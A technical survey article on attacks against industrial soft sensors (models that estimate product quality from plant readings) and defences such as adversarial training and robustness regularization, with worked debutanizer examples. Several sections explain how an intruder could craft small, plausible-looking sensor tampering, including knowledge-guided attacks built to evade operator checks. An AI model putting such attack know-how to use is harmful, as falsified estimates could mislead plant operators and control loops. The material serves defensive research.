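# Adversarial training and robustness regularization for industrial soft sensors

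## Soft sensors and worst-case errors in their inputs

A soft sensor is a mathematical model that estimates a quantity that is difficult or expensive to measure in an industrial plant, such as the concentration of a product, from readings that ordinary instruments supply all the time, such as temperatures, pressures and flow rates. Engineers also call it a virtual sensor or an inferential estimator. These readings are its auxiliary variables, and the quantity it estimates is its primary variable. *Comprehensive Analysis on Machine Learning Approaches for Interpretable and Stable Soft Sensors* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to a 1972 paper by Weber and Brosilow on controlling a process through "secondary" variables. The name spread in the mid-1980s, and soft sensors now run in refineries, cement works, power stations, paper mills and wastewater plants.

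A soft sensor's estimate depends entirely on its input readings, so errors in the readings become errors in the estimate. Their effect depends on their pattern as much as on their size. Small errors in the directions the model is most sensitive to move the estimate several times further than random noise of the same size. Since about 2022, a small group of researchers has studied how someone could produce such errors on purpose and how to build soft sensors that react less to them.

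### Why plants use soft sensors, and how engineers build them

Product quality is usually hard to measure. Hardware sensors need frequent servicing in hostile conditions, can disturb the process flow, measure with a delay and are expensive (Perera, Ratnaweera and colleagues, 2023, *The role of artificial intelligence-driven soft sensors in advanced sustainable process industries*). Plants therefore send samples to a laboratory, usually once per eight-hour shift or once per day (*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, 2024). Even when quality readings arrive every 30 minutes, which *The Value and Use of Data in Chemical Engineering Practice* (2022) describes as not uncommon, a disturbance can push the product out of specification before anyone knows. A soft sensor estimates quality at every time step, so it can replace slow laboratory work, and it can also stand in for a failed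 physical sensor (*Towards the Automation of a Chemical Sulphonation Process with Machine Learning*, 2020). Some plants feed the estimate straight into a control loop, where a wrong estimate leads to a wrong control action without a person checking it first.

Engineers can write a soft sensor's model from physical and chemical laws, fit it to past plant data, or combine the two. The literature on attacks and defences mostly concerns fitted models, especially neural networks. To build a fitted model, an engineer chooses which readings to use and fits a regression from them to the primary variable. The fitting uses past records that contain both the readings and a measured value of the primary variable. The engineer scales each input to run from 0 to 1 over its historical range, then adjusts the model's parameters until the average squared difference between estimate and measurement is small.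 Finally, the engineer tests the model's predictions on data not used in the fitting.

Plants produce few labelled records. One laboratory sample per shift gives about 1,100 a year, while the instruments may log tens of thousands of input records in the same time. Plants also change as catalysts age, instruments drift and operators move to new setpoints. *Graph neural networks for soft sensors* (Theisen, Meesters and Schweidtmann, 2026) adds that a fitted model may have learned correlations with no causal basis that fail once conditions shift. Plants respond by retraining on recent data or by bias updating, which moves the estimates towards the latest laboratory result. Bias updating eventually corrects a steady error, but with one sample per shift and an estimate every 15 minutes, about 32 wrong estimates can go out first.

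### The debutanizer and the sulfur recovery unit

Soft-sensor papers often use two public data sets. One comes from a debutanizer, a refinery distillation column that separates butane and lighter gases, which leave at the top, from stabilised gasoline, which leaves at the bottom. The refinery wants as little butane as possible in the bottom stream. The gas chromatograph that measures it sits on the overhead of a later column, so the reading arrives 30 to 75 minutes late, according to *Real-time quality monitoring in debutanizer column with regression tree and ANFIS* (Siddharth, Pathak and Pani, 2018). The soft sensor estimates the butane content immediately from seven readings: top temperature, top pressure, reflux flow, flow to the next process, the temperature at the sixth tray, and two temperatures at the bottom. The data set holds 2,394 records, which cover about 25 days of operation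 at the usual assumption of one record every 15 minutes.

The sulfur recovery unit removes sulfur compounds from acid gas before a refinery releases it. Wang, Yang and Lou (2024) report in *Approximated Orthogonal Projection Unit* that the hydrogen sulfide and sulfur dioxide in the tail gas frequently damage the analysers that measure them, which then have to be removed for maintenance. The soft sensor predicts both concentrations from two gas flows and three air flows, and the dataset contains 10,080 records. A control loop adjusts one of the air flows according to the tail-gas analysis, so part of that flow's correlation with the sulfur gases reflects the controller rather than the chemistry.

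Published accuracies on the debutanizer differ a great deal, only partly because of the models. Ribeiro, Marchioro and Reynoso-Meza (2020), in *Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimization Design of a Butane Content Soft Sensor*, collected earlier results whose test sets ranged from 298 to 1,197 records. Some models also received the delayed butane readings as extra inputs. Their own model, which had such readings among its candidate inputs, reached a root-mean-square error of 0.0187 on the second half of the record in time order. Siddharth and colleagues got 0.0672 from current readings only, on a validation half that an algorithm selected by the distances between records rather than by time. Measuring how much a defence reduces accuracy requires holding the split and the inputs fixed, or differences of this kind will outweigh the defence's effect.

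### Perturbation sets and the errors they allow

A soft sensor's input readings can be wrong because an instrument drifts or fails, or because someone gets into the plant's network, now often linked to company and public networks, and changes the readings before they reach the model. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider such attacks in *Adversarial Robustness Enhancement for Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors*, and warn that a false estimate could lead operators to cut the feed needlessly or lower a reaction temperature that was correct. Faults and attacks share some mathematics, and *A zero shot soft sensor modeling approach* (2023) uses deliberately harmful inputs in training as a substitute for faulty instruments. A random fault will seldom be the worst one possible, but a limit on the effect of the worst one covers it too.

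To say what "worst" means, one has to fix which changes to allow. The perturbation set is the collection of all altered inputs that a defence is meant to withstand. In its most common form every reading may move by at most ε, the perturbation budget, in either direction. For a vector x of scaled readings, the set contains every x′ with

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for each reading i.

With ε = 0.02, every reading can be off by up to 2% of its range at the same time. Researchers call this an ℓ∞ budget, after the norm that is the size of the largest single change.

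Write f(x) for the soft sensor's estimate and y for the true value. The clean error is |f(x) − y|, the error on unaltered data. The worst-case error is the largest value that |f(x′) − y| takes anywhere in the perturbation set, and since the unaltered x belongs to the set, it is never smaller than the clean error. An attack is a procedure that searches the set for a damaging x′. Whatever it finds is an adversarial example, and the error there is the attack error. For any one record, then,

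attack error ≤ worst-case error.

The error found by an attack is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, so a low value may mean that the model is insensitive or that the search was poor. For some models, it is also possible to prove an upper bound on the worst-case error, called a certified bound.

The gap between clean and attack error can be modest on a real task. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-Based Soft Sensors* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results for an undefended network that estimates the thermal deformation of a rotor. The network's mean absolute error (MAE) was 0.033 to 0.039 on four sets of normal test data. Small perturbations from four different attacks raised it to between 0.038 and 0.045, an increase of 8% for the weakest attack and 36% for the strongest. The network's worst-case error is at least as high as the error under these attacks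 and could be much higher.

These definitions use y, which is unknown during operation and is what the soft sensor estimates. *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (2018) assumes that the model is nearly right, so that f(x) can replace y. The attacker then moves the output as far as possible from f(x). The shift is the distance the estimate moves, |f(x′) − f(x)|. The worst-case error is at most the clean error plus the largest shift.

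### How attacks search the perturbation set

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the error L with respect to the inputs, then in a single step moves every reading by the full ε in whichever direction raises the error, giving x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L). For squared error, the gradient is 2(f(x) − y)∇f(x), so the step raises an estimate that is already too high. If an attacker uses f(x) in place of y, the gradient is zero, and the search has to start from a slightly altered input instead.

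Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small FGSM steps, recomputing the gradient after each and moving any reading that has left the perturbation set back to its edge. Guo, Chen and colleagues use a variant with twenty steps of 0.0025, for a total change of at most 0.05. Because a network's sensitivities change from point to point, PGD usually finds larger errors than FGSM, though it can still stop at a local maximum of the error.

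FGSM and PGD require the model's gradients, which an outsider may not have. In a transfer attack, the outsider trains a substitute soft sensor on intercepted data, computes adversarial examples on the substitute, and feeds them to the real sensor, hoping that both models share weaknesses.

### The linear case, worked through

For a linear soft sensor no search is necessary, because the worst case has a formula. Let the estimate be f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, and let the readings change by δ₁, …, δ_d. The estimate then shifts by

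w₁δ₁ + … + w_d δ_d.

Each term involves one reading only, so an attacker can maximise each one separately. The largest possible value of wᵢδᵢ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε is ε|wᵢ|, which the attacker reaches by moving the reading up if its weight is positive and down if it is negative. Added together, these give a largest shift of ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|). The set is symmetric, so the attacker can get the same shift downwards by reversing every sign, and will choose whichever direction the estimate already errs in. Hence

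worst-case error = clean error + ε × (sum of absolute weights).

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (2023) uses this expression as its loss for each record. FGSM finds the exact worst case for a linear model because the model's gradient is the same everywhere.

An illustrative model of the debutanizer could have these invented weights: 0.6 for top temperature, −0.5 for top pressure, 0.4 for reflux flow, 0.3 for flow to the next process, −0.2 for the sixth-tray temperature and 0.1 for each of the two bottom temperatures. Their absolute values add up to 2.2, so with ε = 0.02 the largest shift is 0.02 × 2.2 = 0.044. Changes of 2% in the inputs can therefore shift the output by up to 4.4% of its range. Ribeiro and colleagues quote a mean absolute error of 0.048 for Siddharth and colleagues' regression tree on the real column, so a shift of this size would roughly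 double an ordinary error.

If the same seven readings instead carry independent random noise, uniform between −0.02 and 0.02, the noise on each reading has a standard deviation of 0.02/√3, or about 0.0115. The variances of independent errors add, so the estimate has a standard deviation of 0.0115 × √(0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01), or about 0.011. The worst-case shift is about four times as large. Random noise could also produce it, but only if all seven errors were near their limits and had the right signs. The chance that noise moves this estimate by 0.040 or more in either direction is about one in 1.8 million, which is roughly once in fifty years at one record every 15 minutes.

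The discrepancy grows with the number of inputs. With d equally weighted inputs, the worst shift is proportional to d and the standard deviation of the noise is proportional to √d. Their ratio is √(3d), which is 4.6 for seven inputs and 17 for a hundred. Testing with random noise, the natural choice for an engineer, therefore becomes a poorer guide to the worst case as inputs are added.

Correlated inputs can make a model sensitive to input errors in a way that doesn't show up on clean data. Suppose the two bottom thermometers of the debutanizer always agree closely, and the fitted model gives them weights of 3 and −2. On normal records the pair behaves like a single thermometer of weight 1, so a model with a weight of 0.5 on each would fit just as well. But errors of up to ε in each reading can shift the first model's prediction by 5ε and the second's by only ε, or 0.10 against 0.02 at the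 budget used above. Regression on a few combinations of the inputs, usually by principal components regression or partial least squares, became popular in chemical engineering because plant variables correlate so strongly, and it tends to avoid such large opposing weights.

Squaring the error makes the penalty steeper, so when a clean error of 0.03 becomes 0.074 in the worst case, its square grows sixfold. *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* (2024) uses the squared worst-case error, which equals the ordinary squared error plus terms that rise with the sum of absolute weights. Shrinking the weights therefore reduces the worst-case shift, but it also worsens the fit on clean data wherever those weights carried real information about the product.

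### The choice of perturbation set

The analysis so far assumed that every reading can change at once. If a model puts a weight of 1 on the first bottom thermometer and ignores the second, the two readings can shift its output by at most ε. Splitting the weight, 0.5 on each, makes the model less dependent on one instrument. If an attacker can alter both readings, the largest shift is still 0.5ε + 0.5ε = ε, so the split does not help. If the attacker can alter only one, or only one fails, the largest shift falls to 0.5ε. The split also reduces the effect of independent random noise by a factor of √2. Whether redundancy counts as a defence therefore depends on how the perturbation set is chosen, which is separate from the model.

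*Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) uses a set of this more restricted kind. The attacker can change the readings of at most B sensors, possibly with a limit on each, and must also avoid setting off an anomaly detector. Finding the best attack under all those conditions is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves large cases efficiently. Without the detector and for a linear model it is easy, since the attacker simply picks the B largest weights. The form of the budget matters in the same way. *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018) notes that some choices of norm lead to perturbations that change only a few inputs. The seven-weight example gives quite different answers under different sets:

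| Changes allowed | Largest shift of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Every reading by up to 0.02 | 0.044 |
| Any three readings by up to 0.02 each | 0.030 |
| Any one reading by up to 0.02 | 0.012 |
| All readings, with the squared changes adding up to at most 0.02² | 0.019 |
| Temperatures by up to 0.005, pressure by 0.01, flows by 0.03 | 0.031 |

The last row simulates budgets matched to instrument accuracy. A uniform ε is convenient, but it is a fraction of each variable's recorded range, which depends on how tightly the plant has controlled the variable. A 2% budget is 0.2 °C for a temperature that stayed within a 10 °C range and 2 °C for one that varied over 100 °C. If both thermometers are accurate to 0.5 °C, the uniform budget is too small for the first and too large for the second. Budgets of 0.05 and 0.005 of the recorded range would match the instruments. For a linear model, the largest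 shift becomes the sum of εᵢ|wᵢ|, with a separate εᵢ for each reading.

The ranking of the inputs changes with the budget. Under the uniform budget, the top temperature contributes more than any other input, 0.012 of the 0.044 total. Under the instrument budgets, which are also invented, the two flows together contribute 0.021 of the 0.031 total, so a defence that concentrated on the thermometer would protect the wrong instrument. Instrument tolerances suit unintentional measurement error, but they are a poor model of an attacker who controls the data link. Such an attacker can send any number and is limited only by what operators or alarms would notice.

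A box of independent limits also contains inputs that no plant would produce. The readings of a distillation column move together, but the worst combination for the seven weights has the top temperature and both flows reading high while the sixth tray reads low, which might look odd to an operator. The problem is worse for models with engineered inputs. Ribeiro and colleagues derive 171 features from eight signals: past values, differences, and means, minima and maxima over 30 records. If each feature could change separately, the maximum of a window could fall below its mean. It is sounder to allow changes to the raw readings and then recompute the features. One altered reading then changes many features and affects the estimate until it leaves the window.

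### Harm without a decision boundary

Most research on adversarial examples concerns classifiers, where an attack succeeds when it changes the label. A regression model's output is continuous, so almost any change to the inputs moves it a little, and no natural boundary marks a successful attack. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, therefore treat the problem as numerical instability in the fitted function. *Cauchy-Schwarz Divergence Information Bottleneck for Regression* (2024) follows them and reports root-mean-square error under FGSM and PGD instead of a success rate. Researchers who want a yes-or-no outcome have to choose a threshold, as *A Little Fog for a Large Turn* (2020) does when it counts a perturbation only if the output moves by at least a set amount.

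In a plant, the threshold can come from the product specification. *Cyber-Physical LPG Debutanizer Distillation Columns* pairs a model that forecasts the pentane content of a refinery's product with a second one that flags when the content exceeds the limit. The same shift of 0.044 is harmless when the estimate is 0.2 below the limit, but hides an off-specification batch when the true value is 0.03 above it. The direction of the error also matters. A butane estimate that is too low lets saleable gas escape in the debutanizer's bottom stream, while one that is too high may lead operators to use more heat on a separation that was already good enough. Soft-sensor papers mostly report the average error over a test set, which does not distinguish between these cases.

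## Adversarial training of a soft sensor

Adversarial training fits a soft sensor to records whose readings an attack has altered, while keeping the measured value of the primary variable as the target. Where ordinary fitting chooses the model's weights θ to make the average squared error small, adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues made standard in 2018, does the same for the average worst-case squared error:

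minimise over θ the average over records i of [ the largest (f(x′; θ) − yᵢ)² for any x′ in the perturbation set of xᵢ ].

This is a min–max problem. The inner maximisation is the attacker's search for the worst altered input, and the outer minimisation is the engineer's fit of the sensor's weights. The two cannot be solved one after the other, because every change in the weights also changes which altered input is worst.

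### The training loop for a network

For a neural network, training alternates between searching and fitting, one small batch of records at a time:

1. Fit the network to unaltered records in the ordinary way, so that the attack has a working model to search.
2. Draw a batch of records, each with its readings x and its measured value y.
3. For each record, start at x plus a small random offset and run PGD on (f(x′) − y)² for, say, 20 steps to get an altered input x′.
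4. Compute the mixed loss (1 − α)(f(x) − y)² + α(f(x′) − y)², averaged over the batch.
5. Move the weights one small step in the direction that lowers this loss, holding x′ fixed.
6. Return to step 2 and search again, because the x′ that hurt the old weights may be harmless to the new ones.

With 20 attack steps, each weight update needs about 21 gradient computations instead of one. This adds a lot of computation for large image models but little for soft sensors. Guo, Chen and colleagues' network, for example, has about 6,000 weights. It uses eight auxiliary variables to estimate a quality variable in silicon crystal growth, the ratio of the crystal's pulling speed to the temperature gradient at its growing face.

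The weight α sets the balance between unaltered and altered records. Setting α = 0 gives ordinary training, and α = 1 gives the pure min–max problem. The argument for an intermediate value is that most of the data a soft sensor receives in service is unaltered. Guo, Chen and colleagues weight the two errors equally in their domain-adaptive method, which also trains the network to prevent a second network from identifying which records are altered.

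TRADES, a scheme that Zhang and colleagues published in 2019, replaces the altered record's error with the distance the estimate moves:

(f(x) − y)² + (1/t) × the largest (f(x′) − f(x))².

For squared error and t = 1, Peng and Yang (2025), in *Adversarial learning for nonparametric regression*, prove that minimizing the average TRADES loss is nearly the same goal as minimizing the average worst-case squared error. After the variance of the noise in y is subtracted from the average TRADES loss, the average worst-case squared error, measured against the noise-free value, lies between one fifth and twice the remainder. The second term of the TRADES loss does not contain y, so a plant with 1,100 laboratory samples and tens of thousands of unlabelled records could compute that term on all of them.

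TRADES can also make a model seem more robust than it is. *A novel adversarial attack method for time series regression* uses NASA's simulated aircraft-engine data to test an attack that learns by trial and error and needs only the model's outputs. The attack worked on TRADES-trained models where gradient-based attacks did not, but its advantage was smaller against models trained with hybrid adversarial training.

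Guo, Chen and colleagues leave out step 6. They compute adversarial examples for all 10,000 training records once, on a substitute network, and then train the real soft sensor on that fixed set. Ordinary adversarial training on these examples lowered the MAE on altered test records from 0.0031 to 0.0017, but raised it from 0.0012 to 0.0034 on the same records unaltered. Since the unaltered readings belong to the perturbation set, the average worst-case error after training is at least 0.0034, twice the error measured on the altered records. Training reduced the error on those particular altered inputs, but they are no longer close to the worst ones for the model. The fall from 0.0031 to 0.0017 therefore does not by itself show that the worst-case error fell.

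Guo, Li and colleagues report a milder trade-off for their rotor-deformation sensor. Standard adversarial training lowered its error by 7% to 40% under four attacks but raised its error on normal records by 5% to 9%.

### In a linear model, training becomes a penalty on the weights

For a linear soft sensor, the worst-case formula replaces the inner search. In short form it is |r| + εS, where r is the model's clean error on a record and S is the sum of absolute weights. Training therefore minimises the average of (|r| + εS)². Multiplied out, this is

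average of r² + 2εS × (average of |r|) + ε²S².

The last two terms are the penalty. The mixed loss multiplies both by α, so lowering α weakens the penalty without removing it.

The widely used lasso regression method minimises the average of r² plus λS, with a constant λ that the engineer picks. Both lasso and adversarial training tend to set many weights to exactly zero. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, by Antônio Ribeiro and colleagues (not the Ribeiro who built the butane soft sensor), compares the two methods on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten input variables. As the penalty grows, the weights change in almost the same way under both. If the budget instead limits the sum of squared changes, the penalty uses the length of the weight vector, and the result resembles ridge regression, which shrinks weights without setting them to zero.

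Adversarial training replaces Lasso's fixed λ with the factor 2ε × (average of |r|), which adjusts to the noise. If a plant's analyser becomes twice as noisy, the average error roughly doubles and so does the penalty, whereas a Lasso user would have to choose λ again. Ribeiro's group proves that a budget proportional to M√(log p / n) gives the same kind of accuracy guarantee as a Lasso tuned with knowledge of the noise. Here M is the largest input value, p the number of inputs and n the number of records. For seven readings that stay within 0.5 of their means and a year's 1,100 samples, the expression equals 0.021. This is only a rough scale because the theory doesn't specify the constant factor, but it is close to the 2% budgets that soft-sensor work might use.

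A default budget could help plants with too few samples to choose λ in the usual way, by cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) tried one on a genetic data set of 504 wheat lines in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*. The model explained 35% of the variance, against 38% for a cross-validated Lasso, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. A general-purpose solver had not finished after a day, while theirs took under five minutes. Their solver repeats ridge regression, each time giving a record with error r the weight (|r| + εS)/|r|. With εS = 0.044, a record with an error of 0.03 gets a weight of about 2.5 and one with an error of 0.2 gets 1.2. A few bad laboratory values therefore distort the fit less than they would in least squares.

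When the budget is meant to improve accuracy, it can shrink as records accumulate, and in the theory it falls in proportion to 1/√n. A budget meant to stop an attacker cannot shrink this way, because collecting more plant data does not weaken the attacker. Its penalty therefore remains however many records there are, and can become severe. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* gives the exact budget above which every weight becomes zero. On centred data, this is the largest value of |Σᵢ xᵢⱼyᵢ| / Σᵢ|yᵢ| over the inputs j.

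Suppose a single temperature reading determines the butane content exactly and is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 3% of its recorded range. The spread could be this narrow if a few start-ups or upsets have stretched the range. Minimising the loss above leaves the weight at its correct value for budgets up to 0.024 of the range and halves it at 0.03. Above 0.038 the weight is zero, and the soft sensor outputs the average butane content whatever the thermometer reads. Guo, Chen and colleagues' attack allows changes of up to 0.05. A budget expressed as a fraction of the range can therefore exceed a reading's normal variation, and training against it then makes the model ignore the reading.

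Small budgets cause a different problem when there are more inputs than records. Below a certain budget, the adversarially trained model fits every training record exactly, including the laboratory errors, and has the smallest sum of absolute weights of any exact fit. The butane model, with 171 engineered features, would have more inputs than records for its first 57 days if it started from fresh laboratory data at three samples a day.

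A single record with y = 1 and one input equal to 1 shows why. Training minimises |1 − w| + ε|w|, and for any ε below 1 the minimum is at w = 1, a perfect fit. At ε above 1 it jumps to w = 0. Lasso and ridge regression approach an exact fit only as their penalty goes to zero.

### Curved models

For a network, the inner problem has no such formula. Kernel regression is an intermediate case. It maps the readings x to a long list of features φ(x) and fits a linear model to them, so the estimate can be a curved function of the readings. In *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) let the attacker alter the features instead of the readings, which restores the closed form. The loss for a record is (|r| + δ‖f‖)², where δ is the feature budget and ‖f‖ measures the size of the fitted function. Each round of the fit is again a ridge regression, whose computing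 time grows with the cube of the number of records but is manageable for a thousand.

The feature budget also covers changes in the readings, because the kernel fixes how far apart two inputs lie in feature space. For the Gaussian kernel exp(−γd²), inputs a distance d apart have features a distance √(2 − 2exp(−γd²)) apart. If seven readings each move by 0.02, the input moves by 0.053, so with γ = 1 a feature budget of 0.075 covers the change. The error under the best feature attack is then at least as large as the error under the best attack on the readings. The drawback is that training is overly cautious, because it also protects the model against feature values that no set of readings would produce.

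### A target that does not move

Adversarial training of a soft sensor pairs the altered readings x′ with the value y measured for the original readings x, just as an image classifier is trained to label a photograph of a cat as a cat after a few pixels change. For a soft sensor, this assumes that the readings changed and the process did not. The assumption holds for a drifting thermometer or a tampered data link, but not for an actual temperature change, which looks the same in the data.

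The invented debutanizer model gives the top temperature a weight of 0.6, so a real 2% rise in that temperature raises the butane estimate by 0.012. Adversarial training also trains the model on records in which the temperature reads 2% higher but the butane content has not changed. The model can fit both cases only partially, by responding less to temperature, so on clean data it responds too weakly to real changes in the plant.

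In Peng and Yang's main formal definition, the attacker moves the input from x to x′, and the error is the distance between the estimate at x′ and the true function at x. In a distribution shift, the relation between inputs and outputs stays fixed, so when the input changes, the true output changes with it. A change of operating point is a distribution shift, and fixed-target training does not prepare a soft sensor for it.

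When a soft sensor feeds a control loop, an attack on its inputs can also change the quantity it estimates. A false butane estimate makes the controller change the reflux or the reboiler heat, which changes the true butane content. The original target is therefore correct for the attacked record but not for the ones that follow, and a training set of separate records does not capture this feedback.

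Peng and Yang give the lowest error any method can achieve under such attacks when the data are noisy and the fitter knows only that the relation is smooth. This error is the sum of the usual statistical error, which falls as records accumulate, and an error from the attack, which does not. If the output changes at most in proportion to the change in input, the statistical error is of order n^(−1/(2+d)) for n records and d inputs, and the attack error is of order r, the size of the attack. The attack does not change the order of the achievable error while r is below the statistical error.

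With 1,100 records and seven independent inputs, the first term is about 0.46, far above an attack of size 0.02. If the readings vary in only two directions, which is closer to a distillation column, it falls to 0.17. Both figures leave out unknown constants, and the proof assumes inputs spread over the whole range, so they indicate only a tendency for scarce data to limit accuracy before small attacks do in a plant with few samples. Peng and Yang point out that whether adversarial training reaches this best rate is an open question.

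### Attackers without laboratory values

Step 3 of the training loop uses y, which the engineer has for past records but an attacker working on live data does not. Peng and Yang show that, for an attacker who knows the true relation, lacking y reduces the average error the attack can cause by at most the average size of the noise in y. But the attacker would first need to get some idea of the true relation.

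Guo, Liu and Liu, in a 2024 paper in *IEEE Transactions on Industrial Informatics*, get it from a mechanism model, a soft sensor written from physical laws. Their knowledge-guided attack uses the mechanism model's output m as the reference in place of y. Guo, Chen and colleagues, whose first author also wrote the earlier paper, give an objective built on it. The attacker chooses readings within the budget to maximise

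−(m − f(x′))² − r × (a barrier equal to one over the gap between f(x′) and m),

where r is a small constant. The first term rewards estimates near the mechanism model's output. The barrier penalises estimates that coincide with it.

This attacker wants a false estimate that looks believable, because operators who doubt a soft sensor can check it against the mechanism model. Guo, Chen and colleagues add a memory of earlier gradients to the search used in the original knowledge-guided attack, and regard the result as the stronger attack. Its estimates lay on average 0.0002 from the mechanism model's output, against 0.0009 for the original. But it did less damage, with an error of 0.0031 on an untrained soft sensor, compared with 0.0041 under the original attack. A third method, which attacks the output directly and ignores plausibility, produced an error of 0.0114.

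When a model is trained on examples from such an attack, the inner search maximises believability within limits while the outer fit minimises the error against measured values, so training is no longer a min–max problem. The trained model learns to resist the attacks that would get past a watchful operator but may remain open to larger ones. That is defensible if a person or an alarm compares the two models at every time step and the mechanism model has trustworthy inputs. The objective holds m fixed while the readings change, but if both models receive the same tampered signals, m shifts too and the comparison loses much of its value.

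Guo, Chen and colleagues report that the training defence in the 2024 paper combined the knowledge-guided attack with normal adversarial training. They found that the model fitted its adversarial examples and lost accuracy on normal data.

### Adversarial examples against noise and faulty instruments

Adversarial training has also been used to help soft sensors cope with noise and missing data, rather than attacks. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2024) do this in *Adversarial Training-Based Deep Layer-Wise Probabilistic Network for Enhancing Soft Sensor Modeling*. They start from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings into a few hidden variables, each with a probability distribution, and learns to rebuild the readings from them. Their version also learns to predict the primary variable, so the hidden variables keep the information that matters for quality. They stack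 several of these networks and train the result, Adv-DSVAE, with adversarial changes to the last layer of hidden features. The adversarial step improved robustness in their case studies on the debutanizer and a real aluminium electrolysis process.

Adv-DSVAE perturbs the hidden features, so its budget does not directly cover changes in the sensor readings. If the last step from hidden features to estimate is linear, the closed form applies only to that step, and training penalises the sum of its absolute weights. This places no limit on how far a small change in a thermometer reading can move the hidden features. The network could even double its hidden features and halve the output weights, which would halve the penalty without changing any estimate. Variational autoencoders resist this to some extent because their training pulls the hidden variables towards a standard distribution. Kernel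 regression avoids the problem because the kernel fixes the scale of the features in advance, so the feature budget does cover the readings. Adv-DSVAE's adversarial step is better understood as a regulariser for noisy data than as a defence with a known budget.

*A zero-shot soft sensor modeling approach using adversarial learning* addresses sensor faults. Collecting examples of every way a sensor can fail is impractical, so the method trains only on fault-free data and uses adversarial examples in place of the missing faults. A two-stage recurrent network, which processes readings in time order and estimates its own uncertainty, learns to adapt to these examples. The tests used the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant commonly used as a benchmark, and a real multiphase flow process. Accuracy did not degrade significantly when sensors failed during the evaluation.

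Small changes to all readings can stand in for a fault in one sensor only up to a certain size of fault. In the invented debutanizer model, a budget of 0.02 on every reading allows the estimate to shift by up to 0.044. The top thermometer has a weight of 0.6, so a fault in it alone causes a smaller shift than that as long as it is off by less than 7% of its range. The sixth-tray thermometer has a weight of 0.2 and could be off by 22%. A top thermometer stuck 30% too high shifts the estimate by 0.18, four times what the training budget allows. Adversarial examples of this size are a reasonable substitute for drift and bias, but a stuck or dead sensor lies outside the perturbation set, so resistance to it has to come from the rest of the model.

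### Training against changes to a single reading

When the threat is a fault in one instrument, or an intruder who controls only one, the perturbation set can be limited to changes in a single variable. *One-Variable Attack on The Industrial Fault Classification System and Its Defense* (Zhuo, Shardt and Ge, 2022) does this for classifiers that identify plant faults. Its attack does not need the classifier's internals, and it uses a sensitivity matrix to pick a variable whose change will not stand out when an engineer plots the data. On Tennessee Eastman data, the attack succeeded almost as often as the best gradient attack that alters every variable, and on a steel-plate fault data set it succeeded more often. Training on the attack's examples defended against it efficiently and improved the classifiers' accuracy.

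Altering one reading would probably harm a soft sensor less than a classifier, because a soft sensor's output has no class boundary to cross. In the invented linear model, the worst change to a single reading does about a quarter as much damage as changing all seven.

The two kinds of training still affect a soft sensor's weights differently. Training against changes to all readings penalises the sum of the absolute weights, while training against a change to any one reading penalises only the largest absolute weight. If two bottom thermometers always agree, the first penalty does not favour splitting the weight between them, and training often drops one, as Lasso does. The second penalty favours an even split. It also lets the model react fully to a change that several instruments show, which removes part of the sluggishness caused by fixed targets.

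The inner search also becomes easier. With seven readings, trying 41 values of each takes 287 network evaluations and comes very close to the true worst case. This search needs no gradients and cannot get stuck at a local maximum.

Training against changes to all readings at once has worked less well on the same kind of data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Fault Detection and Diagnosis* (2024) compares five defences against six attacks on three types of neural network, all on the Tennessee Eastman process. The existing general-purpose defences greatly reduced the models' quality on original data. The study proposes combining adversarial training with quantization, which rounds readings to coarser steps and so removes many small changes before they reach the model. Zhuo and colleagues' classifiers gained accuracy instead, possibly because their perturbation set is much smaller. A model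 that has to withstand one altered variable can keep using the others.

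## Robust overfitting and the training methods meant to prevent it

Ordinary adversarial training nearly tripled the silicon-crystal sensor's error on unaltered records. Guo, Chen and colleagues call this robust overfitting and designed a training method to prevent it. Outside the soft-sensor field, the term usually refers to another failure, which shows up in different measurements and has a different remedy.

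### Two meanings of the term

In the soft-sensor papers, robust overfitting means that a model fits its adversarial examples so closely that it loses accuracy on normal records. The wider meaning, from *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020), is that a model's error on new adversarial examples rises while its error on the training ones keeps falling. Rice, Wong and Kolter trained image classifiers on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their classifier's error on altered test images was lowest about halfway through training, at 43.2%, and rose to 51.4% by the end, although its error on altered training images had kept falling. Its error on unaltered test images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, so checking only accuracy on normal images would have missed the overfitting.

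In the soft-sensor sense of robust overfitting, clean error rises during training while the error on altered test records stays low, and giving unaltered records more weight in the loss should help. In the wider sense, the error on altered records keeps falling in the training data but starts to rise in the test data, and the remedy is to stop training sooner. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images, attacked them, and kept the version of the network that did best on them. That version misclassified 46.9% of altered test images, almost the same as the 46.7% for the version that scored best on the test set itself. With early stopping, plain adversarial training did as well as TRADES. Weight penalties and two common kinds of data augmentation did no better than early stopping. Only adding unlabelled images, labelled by an ordinary classifier, gave a clear gain, lowering the error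 to 40.2%. The undefended soft sensor could likewise supply targets for a plant's unlabelled records.

Checking whether a soft sensor overfits in the wider sense requires its error on altered records, measured separately for training and test data at several points in training. For ordinary adversarial training, Guo, Chen and colleagues report only the final test errors, which show a loss of clean accuracy but not whether robustness had begun to decline.

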